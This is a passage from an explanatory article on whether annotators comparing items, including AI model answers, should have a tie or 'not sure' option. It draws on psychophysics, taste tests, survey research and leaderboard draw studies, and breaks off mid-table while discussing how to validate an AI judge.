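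Without the button, Dan still repeats his 80 preferences, but he tosses a coin for the other 20 pairs and repeats half of those choices by chance. Carla repeats her 50 preferences. On the 30 pairs that only she had tied, she picks Dan's favorite with probability 75% each time, so she repeats her choice 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). On the 20 pairs that both had tied, she also tosses a coin.

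| | With a tie button | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Carla repeats her own answer | 100% | 79% |
| Dan repeats his own answer | 100% | 90% |
| Carla and Dan agree | 70% | 82.5% |

Forced choice makes Carla and Dan less consistent with their own earlier answers but more consistent with each other. This remains true after correcting for chance. Carla's kappa with her earlier answers falls from 1 to 0.58 and Dan's falls from 1 to 0.80, while their kappa with each other rises.

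Hui and Berberich's workers agreed with each other less when ties were allowed, which is therefore compatible with the finding that people who could defer were more consistent with themselves. The workers barely agreed on which pairs were ties, as people with different thresholds would. Each worker may still have used the tie button consistently, but the experiment did not measure this.

Tie-breaking habits can, however, lower agreement between annotators. Suppose Carla and Dan have the same threshold and tie the same 20 of 100 pairs, so they agree on everything when ties are allowed. Under forced choice, Carla always settles these ties by picking the longer answer and Dan by picking the shorter one. Each still makes the same choices when asked again, but they now disagree with each other on 20% of pairs.

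## Does a forced answer still carry information?

A forced answer often carries some information, because people who think they are guessing tend to be right more than half the time. But guesses also add noise. In an experiment that tested both formats against known correct answers, the extra signal and the extra noise roughly cancelled out.

### Guesses that beat chance

*On Small Differences in Sensation* (Peirce and Jastrow, 1885) used slightly different pressures to test an assumption of 1880s psychologists that two sensations must differ by some minimum ratio before anyone can tell them apart. Participants who said they felt no difference still picked the greater pressure three times out of five, according to the Society for Psychical Research's account of Peirce's work.

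A success rate of 60% is useful when many guesses are combined. If the guesses are independent, the majority of 25 is right about 85% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98%. With a tie button, all these people would have answered "no difference", and this information would have been lost.

Later experiments found similar rates. Participants in *Bidirectional Transfer between Metaphorical Related Domains in Implicit Learning of Form-Meaning Connections*, a study of how people pick up hidden language rules, were right 61% of the time when they said they were guessing. In *Shared and Diverging Neural Dynamics Underlying False and Veridical Perception*, 23 people judged which way a faint striped pattern was tilted. They were right 70% of the time when they were fairly confident they had seen a pattern and 58% of the time when they were not.

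Signal detection theory predicts this result. When an annotator has only a weak impression that one item is better, a forced answer records which item that was, while a tie records only that the impression was weak.

Researchers disagree about whether people are aware of such weak impressions. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* tested people who had missed an unexpected object on a screen. Even those who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing could answer a left-or-right question about it better than chance. *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes* reaches a different conclusion from experiments in which nine people judged two brief displays, only one of which contained a pattern, and chose the judgment they trusted more. The participants in the language study also rated their guesses about 6 percentage points above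 pure chance on average, so some probably had a leaning but still called it a guess. This dispute matters little for annotation, because a tie hides a weak leaning whether or not the annotator is aware of it.

### Forced choice against ratings

Researchers who prefer forced choice for judging images often rely on *Comparison of four subjective methods for image quality assessment* (Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk, 2012), which tested the methods on ten photographs compressed or sharpened to different degrees. Observers rated one image at a time, rated an image and its original, chose the better of two images, or used a slider to show how much better one image was than the other. Seventeen people completed the rating experiments and 11 completed the pairwise ones, three times each.

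The researchers measured how clearly each method separated images of slightly different quality, relative to the spread of the answers. Forced choice did best, and its lead over both rating methods was statistically significant. It was also fast enough for most observers to rank four versions of 97 scenes in half an hour, compared with 65 scenes using the slider and 43 when rating one image at a time.

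This is good evidence for comparing images instead of rating them, but weaker evidence against allowing ties. The slider was the only pairwise method that allowed a tie, because observers could leave it at zero if they saw no difference. When they did, the researchers ranked the two images at random, which discarded any slight preference. Even so, forced choice did not separate images significantly better than the slider. Observers also had to indicate the size of each difference on the slider, which takes longer than pressing a third button for a tie. Mantiuk and colleagues did not test a plain tie option.

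### The dot-counting experiment

Jenadeleh and colleagues tested that option. They showed 254 online workers pairs of images filled with black dots, and the workers had to say which image had more. One image always had 300 dots and the other had between 302 and 340.

Each worker judged 40 pairs in each format, in random order. In one format they had to choose the left or right image, and in the other they could also answer "not sure". The images stayed on screen for five seconds, and workers had three more seconds to answer. Every pair used new dot patterns, so nobody could learn the answers. Each format also included ten easy pairs, with 300 dots in one image and about 450 in the other, to catch people who were clicking without looking. The researchers excluded 19 workers who failed at least three of these or skipped at least five questions, which left 235.

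The study used dots because image quality has no certain right answer. Light compression can remove noise from a photograph, so some people prefer the compressed version to the original.

To summarize the answers, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of right answers at each difference:

share right = ½ + ½ Φ((x − μ) / σ)

Here x is the number of extra dots, μ is the just noticeable difference, at which people are right 75% of the time, and σ controls how gradually the curve rises. Men, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons*, explain that 75% is used because half of the people see the difference, and the other half guess and are right half the time. Jenadeleh and colleagues counted half of the "not sure" answers as right and half as wrong.

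| | Forced choice | With "not sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Deviance from the fitted curve (lower is better) | 37.0 | 23.3 |
| Rank correlation with the true number of dots | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Just noticeable difference | 25.2 dots | 27.1 dots |
| Width of its 95% confidence interval | 3.1 dots | 3.4 dots |
| Median mental demand, out of 100 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| Median overall workload, out of 100 | 57.5 | 57.5 |

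Jenadeleh and colleagues recommend offering the "not sure" option. It improved the fit, raised the correlation with the truth and lowered mental demand, although it made the estimate of the just noticeable difference slightly less precise.

Most of these advantages are uncertain. The confidence intervals for the two correlations were 0.13 and 0.11 wide, about three times the difference between the correlations. The researchers call this difference a medium-sized effect (0.79), but they measured effect sizes relative to the spread across random resamples of the participants. That spread is a standard error, so an effect size of 0.79 means the difference is smaller than its standard error. The same is true of the better fit, which had an effect size of 0.98.

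Some of the better fit is also automatic, because splitting "not sure" answers evenly produces less variation than real guesses do. This alone should lower the deviance by about 12%, but it fell by 37%.

The difference in mental demand was statistically significant but small, and none of the other five workload scales showed a significant difference. If the six scales were independent, the chance of getting at least one significant result by luck would be about one in four.

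The shift in the just noticeable difference is better supported. Its effect size was 2.29, and the curves for the two formats also differed in a separate test (p = 0.02).

### How often were the forced guesses right?

The paper does not estimate how accurate people were when they had to guess, but its published counts make this possible. The workers answered the same 9,332 questions in both formats:

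| | Forced choice | With "not sure" | Change when forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 6,695 | 6,092 | +603 |
| Wrong | 2,637 | 2,309 | +328 |
| Not sure | not possible | 931 | −931 |

If the other answers stayed the same, forced choice turned 931 "not sure" answers into 603 right ones and 328 wrong ones, so about 65% of the guesses were right. The 95% interval is roughly 52% to 77% if every answer counts as independent. Guessing was therefore probably better than chance, but how much better is unclear.

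Forced answers were right 71.7% of the time overall. Splitting the "not sure" answers evenly gives 70.3%, which is too low because it assumes that guesses are right only half the time. Another common method, described in Quirk's, a magazine for market researchers, divides "no preference" answers in the same proportions as the stated preferences. This would give 72.5%, which is too high because people are less accurate when they guess than when they are sure.

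The even split also explains most of the shift in the just noticeable difference. Near that point on the curve, each extra dot raises accuracy by about 0.85 percentage points, so a 1.5-point gap in accuracy corresponds to about 1.7 dots, close to the 1.9 observed. The workers may therefore have seen the dots the same way in both formats.

### Why better guesses may not give better data

Forced choice produced more right answers, but the format with a "not sure" option produced a smoother curve. These results are compatible because the 931 forced guesses also added 328 wrong answers.

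To compare the signal with the noise, score a right answer as 1, a wrong one as −1 and "not sure" as 0. The number of judgments needed to establish which image has more dots is then proportional to

variance of the scores / (average score)²

For forced choice, the average is 0.435 and the variance is 0.811, so the variance divided by the square of the average is 4.29. With "not sure", the average falls to 0.405 and the variance to 0.736, which gives 4.48. The format with "not sure" would therefore need about 4% more judgments, but this difference is far too small for this experiment to establish.

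By the same formula, guesses are worth collecting only if they beat a coin toss by about half as much as definite answers do, when about 10% of answers are "not sure". Definite answers were right 72.5% of the time, so guesses had to be right about 61% of the time.

| | 302 to 320 dots | 322 to 340 dots | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not sure" answers | 575 | 356 | 931 |
| Definite answers that were right | 64% | 81% | 72.5% |
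| Estimated accuracy of the forced guesses | 58% | 76% | 65% |
| Accuracy needed to be worth collecting | 57% | 65% | 61% |

The estimates are above the required accuracy in both halves of the experiment, but the interval for all pairs, 52% to 77%, includes values well below that requirement. Forced guesses can therefore be more accurate than chance and still make the data worse.

Under the threshold model, the guesses would be too inaccurate to be worth collecting. If all the workers had shared one threshold and followed their faint leanings, only about 52% of the guesses would have been right. The figure would be somewhat higher if a few cautious workers gave most of the "not sure" answers. If the true rate is closer to 65%, some workers may have pressed "not sure" to save effort and looked more carefully when they had to choose.

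Studies of hearing and vision also suggest that guessing has drawbacks. Jenadeleh and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Christian Kaernbach, in which six people listened for a short tone hidden in noise. The tone's volume relative to the noise changed with their answers, in order to find the faintest tone each person could hear. If someone hears nothing but guesses correctly, the tone can become fainter still. When people could say they were unsure, the estimates were no less reliable and the procedure was slightly more efficient.

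*Statistical properties of forced-choice psychometric functions* (McKee, Klein and Teller, 1985) found that threshold estimates from forced choice were about twice as variable as those from asking people whether they saw something. With forced choice, accuracy can only range from 50% to 100%, so the same number of answers gives a less precise estimate of the threshold. But a yes-or-no question differs from a tie option, and its results depend on how willing each person is to say yes.

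### Preferences between identical samples

A tie button doesn't remove all the guesses. When food researchers secretly serve the same product twice in a taste test, most people still state a preference.

In *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003) gave more than 2,000 consumers pairs of samples that were meant to be identical. When the samples were potato chips and there was a single "no preference" option, only about 30% chose it. Moving that option to the top, middle or bottom of the answer sheet made no significant difference. Offering two or three versions of "no preference" raised the share to as much as 60%.

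Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019), in *Biases in paired preference tests*, did a similar test with grapefruit juice.

| Identical samples | "No preference" | Stated a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Potato chips, one "no preference" option | about 30% | about 70% |
| Potato chips, two or three such options | up to about 60% | at least about 40% |
| Grapefruit juice, 96 Americans | 24% | 76% |
| Grapefruit juice, 192 Japanese | 9% | 91% |

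Some of these preferences between identical products may have been sincere, because one potato chip can be crisper than another from the same bag. People may also assume that a researcher who asks them to compare two samples has given them different ones. But these preferences contain no information about which product is better. The tie rate varied with the number of answer options and the consumers' nationality, although every test compared a product with itself.

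Hasegawa and colleagues found no clear tendency to choose the first juice or the one with the higher code number, so the stated preferences did not come from a shared habit of choosing by position.

*Paired preference tests using placebo pairs* uses the answers to identical samples as a baseline, and also found that a majority of consumers stated false preferences. *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) points out that researchers can also use identical pairs to identify and exclude people who avoid the "no preference" option. Evaluators of AI answers could include a few identical pairs for the same purpose. Under forced choice, however, such pairs show only whether people favor a position on the screen.

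The baseline can also reveal divided tastes that forced choice would hide. Suppose people who taste identical juices split 35% to 35%, with 30% expressing no preference. Two different juices then split 46% to 46%, with only 8% expressing no preference. Neither juice is more popular, but the drop in no-preference answers suggests that many people can taste the difference and disagree about which juice is better. Forced choice would probably give 50% to 50% in both cases. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, say that baselines can reveal such divided tastes even when each person makes only one comparison. They also found that one statistical test based on this idea raises too many false alarms unless the baseline comes from a very large sample.

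### From dots to taste

Participants judging dots are all trying to find the same answer, so a faint leaning is either right or wrong, but in matters of taste, people's faint leanings can differ and still be genuine.

Some evidence suggests that forced answers carry some information. In *Preference can be more powerful than detection of oddity* (1992), people tasted two samples of distilled water and one of tap water. They chose the tap water as their favorite more consistently than they identified it as the odd one out. If people who failed to notice a difference had chosen their favorite at random, the group should have identified the tap water more consistently than it preferred it.

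Geelhoed, MacRae and Ennis (1994), in *Preference gives more consistent judgments than oddity*, attributed the result to the structure of the two tasks, not to people having a finer sense for what they like than for what is different. People can find a favorite by picking the sample with the most of some quality, but to find the odd one out they must work out which two samples are most alike. When the preference task was given the same structure as the oddity task, its advantage disappeared. The data fitted a model in which everyone was equally sensitive to the difference, but a quarter of the people preferred distilled water. For that quarter, a faint leaning toward distilled water would be correct, although it goes against the majority.

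The dot experiment also had no truly equal pairs. When people compare AI answers, some pairs may be equally good, and forcing a choice between them adds only noise. Suppose this is true of half the ties, and people choose the better answer 65% of the time in the other half. For the purpose of comparing two AI models, this is equivalent to guesses that are right 57.5% of the time, below the 61% that made guesses worth collecting in the dot experiment. (The exact requirement would differ for AI answers.)

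Forced choice can also reveal a difference that people noticed but considered unimportant. Gur, Rubin and colleagues (1997), in *Forced choice and ordinal discrete rating assessment of image quality*, showed three radiologists 140 pairs of chest X-rays, with one image in each pair compressed to about a sixtieth of its original size. The radiologists judged which image was better for detecting specific abnormalities, once on a five-point scale and once by forced choice.

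On the scale, the radiologists called the images comparable, or equivalent for diagnosis, 88.5% of the time. When they had to choose, they picked the uncompressed image 66.8% of the time. If they had chosen at random on the comparable pairs, that figure would have been at most 56%, even if all their other answers had favored the uncompressed image. Assuming their other answers did not change, they must have chosen the uncompressed image in at least 62% of the pairs they had called comparable.

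The radiologists' forced answers clearly contained information, and Gur and colleagues conclude that radiologists are highly sensitive to small differences between images viewed side by side. But a hospital deciding whether to compress its X-rays needs to know whether those differences affect diagnosis, and for that purpose "equivalent for diagnosis" may be the more useful answer.

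## What does an annotator mean by a tie?

A tie can mean that two answers are equally good, that they are equally bad, that each is better in a different way, that the annotator cannot tell which is better, or that the annotator did not look closely. A single tie button records all five the same way, although each should affect a ranking differently.

Suppose an annotator compares two AI models, X and Y, on 100 prompts. They prefer X's answer 30 times and Y's 20 times, and declare 50 ties. If each tie counts as half a win, X scores 55%. The right score depends on what the ties mean. For simplicity, assume that all 50 mean the same thing:

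| Meaning of the 50 ties | What a ranking should do | X's score against Y |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | Give each model half a win | 55% |
| Equally bad | Give each half a win, but mark both down against other models | 55% |
| X is more accurate, Y has a better style | Rank accuracy and style separately | 80% for accuracy, 30% for style |
| Cannot tell | Ask someone who can | anywhere from 30% to 80% |
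| Did not look closely | Discard the ties | 60% |

The first two rows differ only when a third model enters the ranking. If model Z answers those 50 prompts well, it should tie with X and Y in the first case and beat them both in the second.

In the third row, readers who care only about accuracy would give X all 50 ties, and readers who care only about style would give them all to Y, so no single score suits everyone. (The table assumes both groups agree with the other 50 judgments.) When an annotator chooses a tie because they cannot check a medical claim, X may deserve all of those ties or none of them, and a doctor could find out which. Careless ties contain no information, so X's score should come from the other 50 prompts, as long as the annotator was equally careless about both models.

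LMArena's separate buttons for a tie and for "neither" distinguish the first two meanings, but not the other three.

### Testing for indifference with a small improvement

Economists and philosophers have a test for distinguishing indifference from indecision. Suppose someone asks an AI model how to tell a friend that their business plan is bad. Answer A is frank, answer B is gentle, and the annotator calls them a tie. The researcher then adds a useful example to A, and the annotator prefers this new version, A+, to A.

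If A and B were equally good, A+ must now be better than B:

A ~ B and A+ ≻ A imply A+ ≻ B

An indifferent annotator will therefore choose A+ over B, but one who was torn between frankness and gentleness may still be torn, since one more example does little to settle which matters more.

The test is less reliable for annotators with a decision threshold. Suppose A is worth 0 to an annotator, B is worth 0.4 and A+ is worth 0.6, and the annotator calls any difference below 0.5 a tie. They prefer A+ to A but tie B with both. The annotator can compare all three answers and is only ignoring small differences, but the result looks like indecision. This pattern of two ties and a preference also fails Amidei's transitivity test.

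The researcher can solve this problem by improving A+ until the annotator prefers the result, A++, to A+. Each of the two improvements must be larger than the threshold t, so A++ is more than 2t better than A. Since A and B tied, B is at most t better than A, so A++ is more than t better than B. If the annotator still cannot choose between A++ and B, a fixed threshold cannot be the reason. Real annotators perceive differences with some noise, so the researcher would have to repeat the comparisons.

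Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact rationality conditions under which tests of this kind reveal incomplete preferences. They also conclude that rational choice may still be possible when a test reveals such preferences.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) separates indifference from inner conflict and argues that both are useful to people looking for a consensus. An indifferent person can accept either outcome, while a conflicted person finds the choice morally difficult. Under forced choice, both kinds of answer look like genuine endorsements.

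### Gerasimou's gift-card experiment

Georgios Gerasimou, who also worked on the headset experiments, tried to identify both states from people's choices alone. *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), an earlier version of the study, describes the design. The options were six bundles, each made up of two £10 gift cards for supermarkets, coffee shops, a bookshop or restaurants. Each of the 282 participants saw 50 menus of two, three or four bundles, and could select as many from each menu as they liked. Half had to select at least one, and the other half could also answer "I'm not choosing now".

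At the end, the researcher drew one menu at random for each person. What happened next depended on their earlier answer to that menu:

- People who had selected some of the bundles chose one of these and kept all their cash. Switching to a bundle they had not selected cost them part of it.
- People who had selected every bundle kept all their cash and received a bundle at random.
- People who had deferred chose a bundle now and paid a small fee.

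Selecting everything is therefore safe for someone who is indifferent, but risky for someone who likes one of the bundles less than the others.

Gerasimou compared each person's answers with three models. In the first, people can compare all the bundles and select the best one, or all those tied for best. The other two allow for incomplete preferences. In the second model, people choose only if some bundle is at least as good as all the others, and otherwise defer. Offered two bundles, they select both if the two are equally good, but defer if they cannot compare them. In the third, people select every bundle except those they like less than another on the menu.

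Indecision is harder to spot in the last model, because a person offered only X and Y selects both whether they are indifferent or undecided. But if the menu also contains a bundle that they prefer to X and cannot compare with Y, they will leave out X and keep Y, which would make no sense if X and Y were equally good. This is the small-improvement test again, with the added bundle as the improvement on X. It is not conclusive, because a model with no indifference can explain the same choices.

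In the newest summary of results from *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2026) reports that about 55% of participants fit one of the three models well. The model with complete preferences was best for 33% of all participants, and the models with incomplete preferences were best for 22%. On average, indifference accounted for up to 19% of possible comparisons, or about three of the 15 pairs of bundles.

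The overall figure of 22% conceals a large difference between the two groups. The earlier version gives the breakdown, with slightly different totals:

| Best explanation | Had to choose | Could defer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete preferences | 46% | 24% |
| Incomplete preferences | 9% | 33% |
| None of the three models | 45% | 42% |

People who could defer appeared almost four times as likely to have incomplete preferences as people who could not. Part of this difference comes from the method, since one of the models predicts deferrals and only the first group could defer. But the result also means that researchers will find little indecision if they give people no way to express it.

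Participants selected every bundle on 8.5% of menus when they had to choose and on 6.9% when they could defer, a statistically significant difference. Some undecided participants probably selected everything because they could not defer. Similarly, if annotators have a tie button but no way to skip a pair, some of their ties may come from indecision.

In the earlier version, models with incomplete preferences best described 57 people. Of these, 36 were indifferent about some pairs and undecided about others, and a single tie button would have recorded indifference and indecision as the same answer.

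These classifications are approximate. The earlier version counted a model as a good explanation if it fitted at least 40 of a person's 50 answers. That threshold is well above chance, since no model fitted more than 32 answers from any simulated person who chose at random. But only 15 participants fitted a model perfectly, and over 40% fitted none well.

### Draws between AI models

Leaderboards usually treat a draw as evidence that two AI models are equally good. Raphael Tang and colleagues tested this assumption in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. They used three public datasets, with 106,000 votes on text models, 24,000 on models that search the web and 30,000 on models that interpret images. Draws made up 30% to 40% of the votes.

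In an analysis of which kinds of question lead to draws, GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 of the text queries for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for queries rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely for those rated 0 for subjectivity. If other queries end in a draw 35% of the time, the rate would be 48% for the easiest queries and 47% for the most objective.

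Tang and colleagues suggest that almost any model can answer a very easy question, and that two models are likely to give the same answer to a very objective one. Both kinds of question would produce ties that mean "equally good", even between models of very different ability. The most subjective queries had fewer ties, possibly because people react more strongly to creative writing. Other ratings made no significant difference. If many ties meant "equally bad", they should also have been more common for the hardest queries, although a sample of 3,000 could miss a small effect.

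The researchers also found that ignoring draws when updating the models' ratings improved predictions of later votes, including draws, by an average of 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating system. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference. The gain was largest for Elo, a system from chess, and smallest for TrueSkill, which has a built-in margin for draws. Part of the problem may therefore be how some rating systems handle draws.

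### Are draws more common between similar models?

Tang and colleagues found almost no link between draws and the gap in two models' ratings. Wilson Lee got a different result in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, which looks at 34 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes each. Lee calculated each pair's tie rate and margin, which is how far the winner's share of the decisive votes exceeded 50%. Pairs with larger margins tended to have lower tie rates, with a correlation of −0.575. Ties do not count toward the margin, so a high tie rate does not automatically lower it.

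If the 34 pairs are independent, the 95% interval for the correlation is about −0.77 to −0.29. They probably are not independent, because the same model can appear in several pairs. The median tie rate of 21.1% for closely matched models comes from only six pairs.

Lee compares pairs of models, each with hundreds of votes, while Tang and colleagues analyze single votes. Most of the variation in whether a single vote is a draw has nothing to do with which models are competing. Given the spread of tie rates in Lee's data, a correlation of −0.575 across pairs would shrink to between −0.1 and −0.2 for single votes. This explains why closeness can matter and still be of little use for predicting the next vote.

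However, it does not explain the whole conflict. Tang and colleagues grouped their votes by rating gap and compared how often votes in each group ended in a draw. Grouping averages out the randomness of single votes, so a strong effect should still have been visible.

The studies also measure closeness differently. Lee uses two models' head-to-head results, while Tang and colleagues use ratings, which combine each model's results against all its opponents. Two models with similar ratings may still have a lopsided record against each other.

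A more important difference may be how far apart the models were. In Lee's median pair, the better model won 82% of the decisive votes. In the text dataset of Tang and colleagues, even the best rating system predicted the winner of only 62% of decisive votes, which suggests that most of the models were much closer together. Davidson's tie model shows how much this matters. If equally strong models tie 35% of the time, it predicts the following rates:

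| Split of the decisive votes | Tie rate |
|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 35% |
| 62 to 38 | 34% |
| 75 to 25 | 32% |
| 82 to 18 | 29% |

The tie rate barely changes until one model is far better than the other. Tang and colleagues found that it dropped by 4% to 11% at the largest rating gaps, which is about what the statistical model predicts for splits between 70 to 30 and 78 to 22. Their result is therefore compatible with a real but small increase in ties as the compared models become more closely matched.

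Lee's tie rates fall more steeply than Davidson's model predicts. If equally strong models tie 21% of the time, Davidson's model predicts 17% ties for a split of 82 to 18, but the median across all of Lee's pairs was 11.4%. Lee had only six closely matched pairs, so chance could account for some of this difference. The datasets may also define ties differently. If Lee counted only votes for "tie" and Tang and colleagues also counted "neither", that could explain much of the gap between Lee's 11.4% and their 30% to 40%.

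To reconcile the studies, someone would have to calculate both measures of closeness from the same votes, compare queries of similar difficulty, and count "both good" and "both bad" separately. The text dataset is large enough to try this, but its 55 models form up to 1,485 pairs, with an average of only about 71 votes per pair, so the margins for most pairs would be imprecise.

### Does a tie button invite people to save effort?

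Survey researchers have long argued about a similar option, "don't know" or "no opinion". Many thought it relieved people without an opinion of the pressure to invent one. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) tested the opposing view that the option encourages satisficing, or settling for an easy answer instead of thinking hard enough to give a good one.

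Krosnick and colleagues analyzed nine experiments from three household surveys conducted in person or by telephone around 1990. The "no opinion" option appealed most to people with the least education, which the researchers used as a measure of cognitive skill. Offering the option reduced the number of usable answers without making the remaining ones better. If it had mainly removed people who would otherwise have guessed, the remaining answers should have improved. The researchers concluded that the option discourages some people from reporting opinions they have, and many survey organizations stopped offering it.

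Carterette's team left out an "equal" button because of a similar worry.

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, argue that people who know little about an issue may guess if they have to answer. They asked 4,810 Americans online whether they supported or opposed eight policies, such as a higher minimum wage or a cut in capital gains tax. A randomly chosen group could answer "don't know", and everyone could skip questions. People with less political knowledge were more likely to answer "don't know" when they had that option.

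People who were offered a "don't know" option but gave an opinion anyway were more confident in their answers than people who weren't offered it. This supports the view that forced answers include guesses, but it doesn't show that the option improved anyone's answers. The least certain people could answer "don't know", which raises the average confidence of those who gave an opinion.

Later in the survey, the researchers repeated three of the questions and swapped which group could answer "don't know". One person who had used the option the first time complained that their second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

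On some issues, offering a no-opinion option changed overall support for a policy, generally by one to three percentage points. It had a larger effect on differences between social groups when the questions were demanding. Guessing can create such differences by itself. Suppose 70% of people with an opinion support a policy, whether they are well informed or not. If 5% of the well informed have no opinion and guess at random, their group's measured support is 69%. If 40% of the poorly informed do the same, their group's measured support is 62%. The groups appear to differ by 7 points, although support is the same among those with an opinion. Forced choice could create the same false difference between expert annotators and crowd workers.

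Elkjær and Wlezien acknowledge that people without an opinion may use simple cues instead of guessing at random. These people's answers could then raise or lower measured support, much as an annotator's tie-breaking habit can favor one AI model.

Both sides may be right about different people. Forcing a choice improves the answers of people who could form an opinion with a little effort, but people who lack the necessary knowledge can only guess. The first group may be more common in annotation than in surveys, because annotators have the items in front of them and can look again. Some workers in the dot-counting experiment may have done this when they had to choose. But looking again won't help an annotator who can't judge whether a proof is correct.

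Gerasimou's participants do not seem to have deferred just to finish sooner. According to *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab*, they took about 6 seconds to defer on menus of two bundles, 10 seconds on menus of three and 13 on menus of four, so they had probably considered the options. (Some of the extra time may have gone into scrolling, because the button to defer was at the bottom of the list.)

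People who could not defer their choice tended to select bundles nearer the top of the list. Gerasimou suggests that some of them took the first acceptable option because they had no other way to avoid a hard decision. Forced choice may therefore not prevent people from saving effort, and it makes careless answers harder to detect because they look like any other preference.

In both of Gerasimou's groups, people who chose faster were more consistent on average, possibly because they had clearer preferences. Evaluators therefore cannot discard answers as careless just because they were fast.

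## How does the format change rankings and training of AI models?

A tie has to become a number before it can affect a ranking, and the choice of number can decide which AI model comes first. Suppose three models each face the same opponent in 100 comparisons:

| Model | Wins | Losses | Ties | Score if ties are dropped | Score if ties are half-wins | Score if ties are losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
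| X | 40 | 30 | 30 | 57% | 55% | 40% |
| Y | 35 | 20 | 45 | 64% | 57.5% | 35% |
| Z | 10 | 5 | 85 | 67% | 52.5% | 10% |

Each way of counting ties ranks a different model first. Z leads when ties are dropped, although that leaves only 15 of its comparisons. Y leads when ties count as half-wins, because it has the largest surplus of wins over losses. X leads when ties count as losses, because it has the most outright wins.

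Counting ties as losses also means that a model scoring below 50% isn't necessarily worse than its opponent. X scores 40%, but its opponent would score only 30% by the same rule. The rule still makes sense for a company that will replace its current model only if the new one is noticeably better. A general ranking should either drop ties or count them as half-wins, and evidence from the arena votes that Tang and colleagues studied slightly favors dropping them.

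### How many judgments does a close comparison need?

Wilson Lee's *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* estimates the number of votes needed to tell two models apart:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is the better model's margin over 50% among decisive votes. This many decisive votes give a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. If the better model wins 56% of decisive votes, δ is 0.06 and detecting the difference takes about 731 decisive votes.

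In the median pair of well-sampled models on Chatbot Arena, 26 decisive votes would be enough. Close pairs need far more:

| Dataset | Pairs with a margin of at most 10 points | Their median margin | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (text) | 6 of 34 | 7.2 points | 506 |
| MT-Bench (text) | 3 of 15 | 3.7 points | 1,878 |
| Pick-a-Pic (images) | 710 of 5,016 | 4.5 points | about 1,300 |
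| BigCodeArena (programs) | 27 of 66 | 4.9 points | about 1,100 |

The last two numbers come from applying the formula to the median margins. Lee gives about 1,600 and 1,364, which would fit a 95% chance of detection. Those two datasets include comparisons with as few as ten decisive votes, so many of their margins are imprecise. Lee's main warning still holds. A study with 200 votes that finds no difference between two similar models has not shown that they are equal.

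Lee then recalculated the Arena margins under three rules for ties. For the pair at the 10th percentile, which is closer than nine-tenths of the others, the margin was 13.3 points with ties dropped, 10.5 with ties counted as half-wins, and 9.3 with ties counted against whichever model was listed first. The number of votes needed was 186, 300 and 385, respectively. Lee concludes that including ties makes differences harder to detect. Elsewhere the paper puts the 10th percentile at 8.2 points with ties dropped, so the comparison between rules is more useful than the exact values.

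For half-wins, this conclusion comes from the formula, which assumes that every vote is a win or a loss. Half-wins vary less than wins and losses do, so a smaller margin is enough. Model X from the first table shows the effect:

| How annotators and researchers handle ties | X's score | Total judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tie button, ties dropped | 57.1% | 736, of which 515 are decisive |
| Tie button, ties count as half-wins | 55% | 736 |
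| Forced choice, annotators toss a coin | 55% | 1,052 |
| Forced choice, would-be ties split like the other votes | 57.1% | 515 |

Dropping ties therefore requires as many judgments as counting them as half-wins. The increase from 186 to 300 disappears when the calculation uses the correct variance and includes the dropped ties in the number of judgments.

Whether annotators can mark a tie matters more than the rule. Forced choice needs 43% more judgments than a tie button if annotators choose at random when they have no preference, but 30% fewer if their faint leanings are as informative as their other votes. The two formats need the same number of judgments when annotators choose X in about 53% of the cases they would otherwise have marked as ties.

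Counting ties as losses is the riskiest rule here. Under that rule, about 263 judgments would be enough to show that X's score is significantly below 50%, even though X wins more often than it loses.

### Forced answers and the choice of an automatic judge

Collecting hundreds of human judgments per comparison is expensive, so developers often use another AI model as the judge. They first check candidate judges against a smaller set of human answers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this check can select the wrong judge when raters are allowed only one answer.

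"Forced choice" here means picking a single option from any list, even one that includes a tie, which is broader than the usual meaning. The alternative is a response set, in which raters select every option they consider reasonable.

Their model of a human rating has three parts:

O = F × E × θ

θ is the share of raters who would accept each combination of options if they paid attention. E describes slips, such as overlooking a reasonable option. F describes which option people pick when they accept more than one but may give only one. O is what the researcher sees, the share of raters who picked each option.

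Suppose raters must label an online comment "toxic" or "not toxic", and nobody slips. Among the human raters, 20% accept only "toxic", 40% accept only "not toxic" and 40% accept both. People in the last group pick "toxic" a quarter of the time. Two AI judges label the same comment repeatedly:

| | Accepts only "toxic" | Accepts only "not toxic" | Accepts both | Picks "toxic" when forced | Accepts "toxic" |
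|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 20% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| Judge 1 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Judge 2 | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

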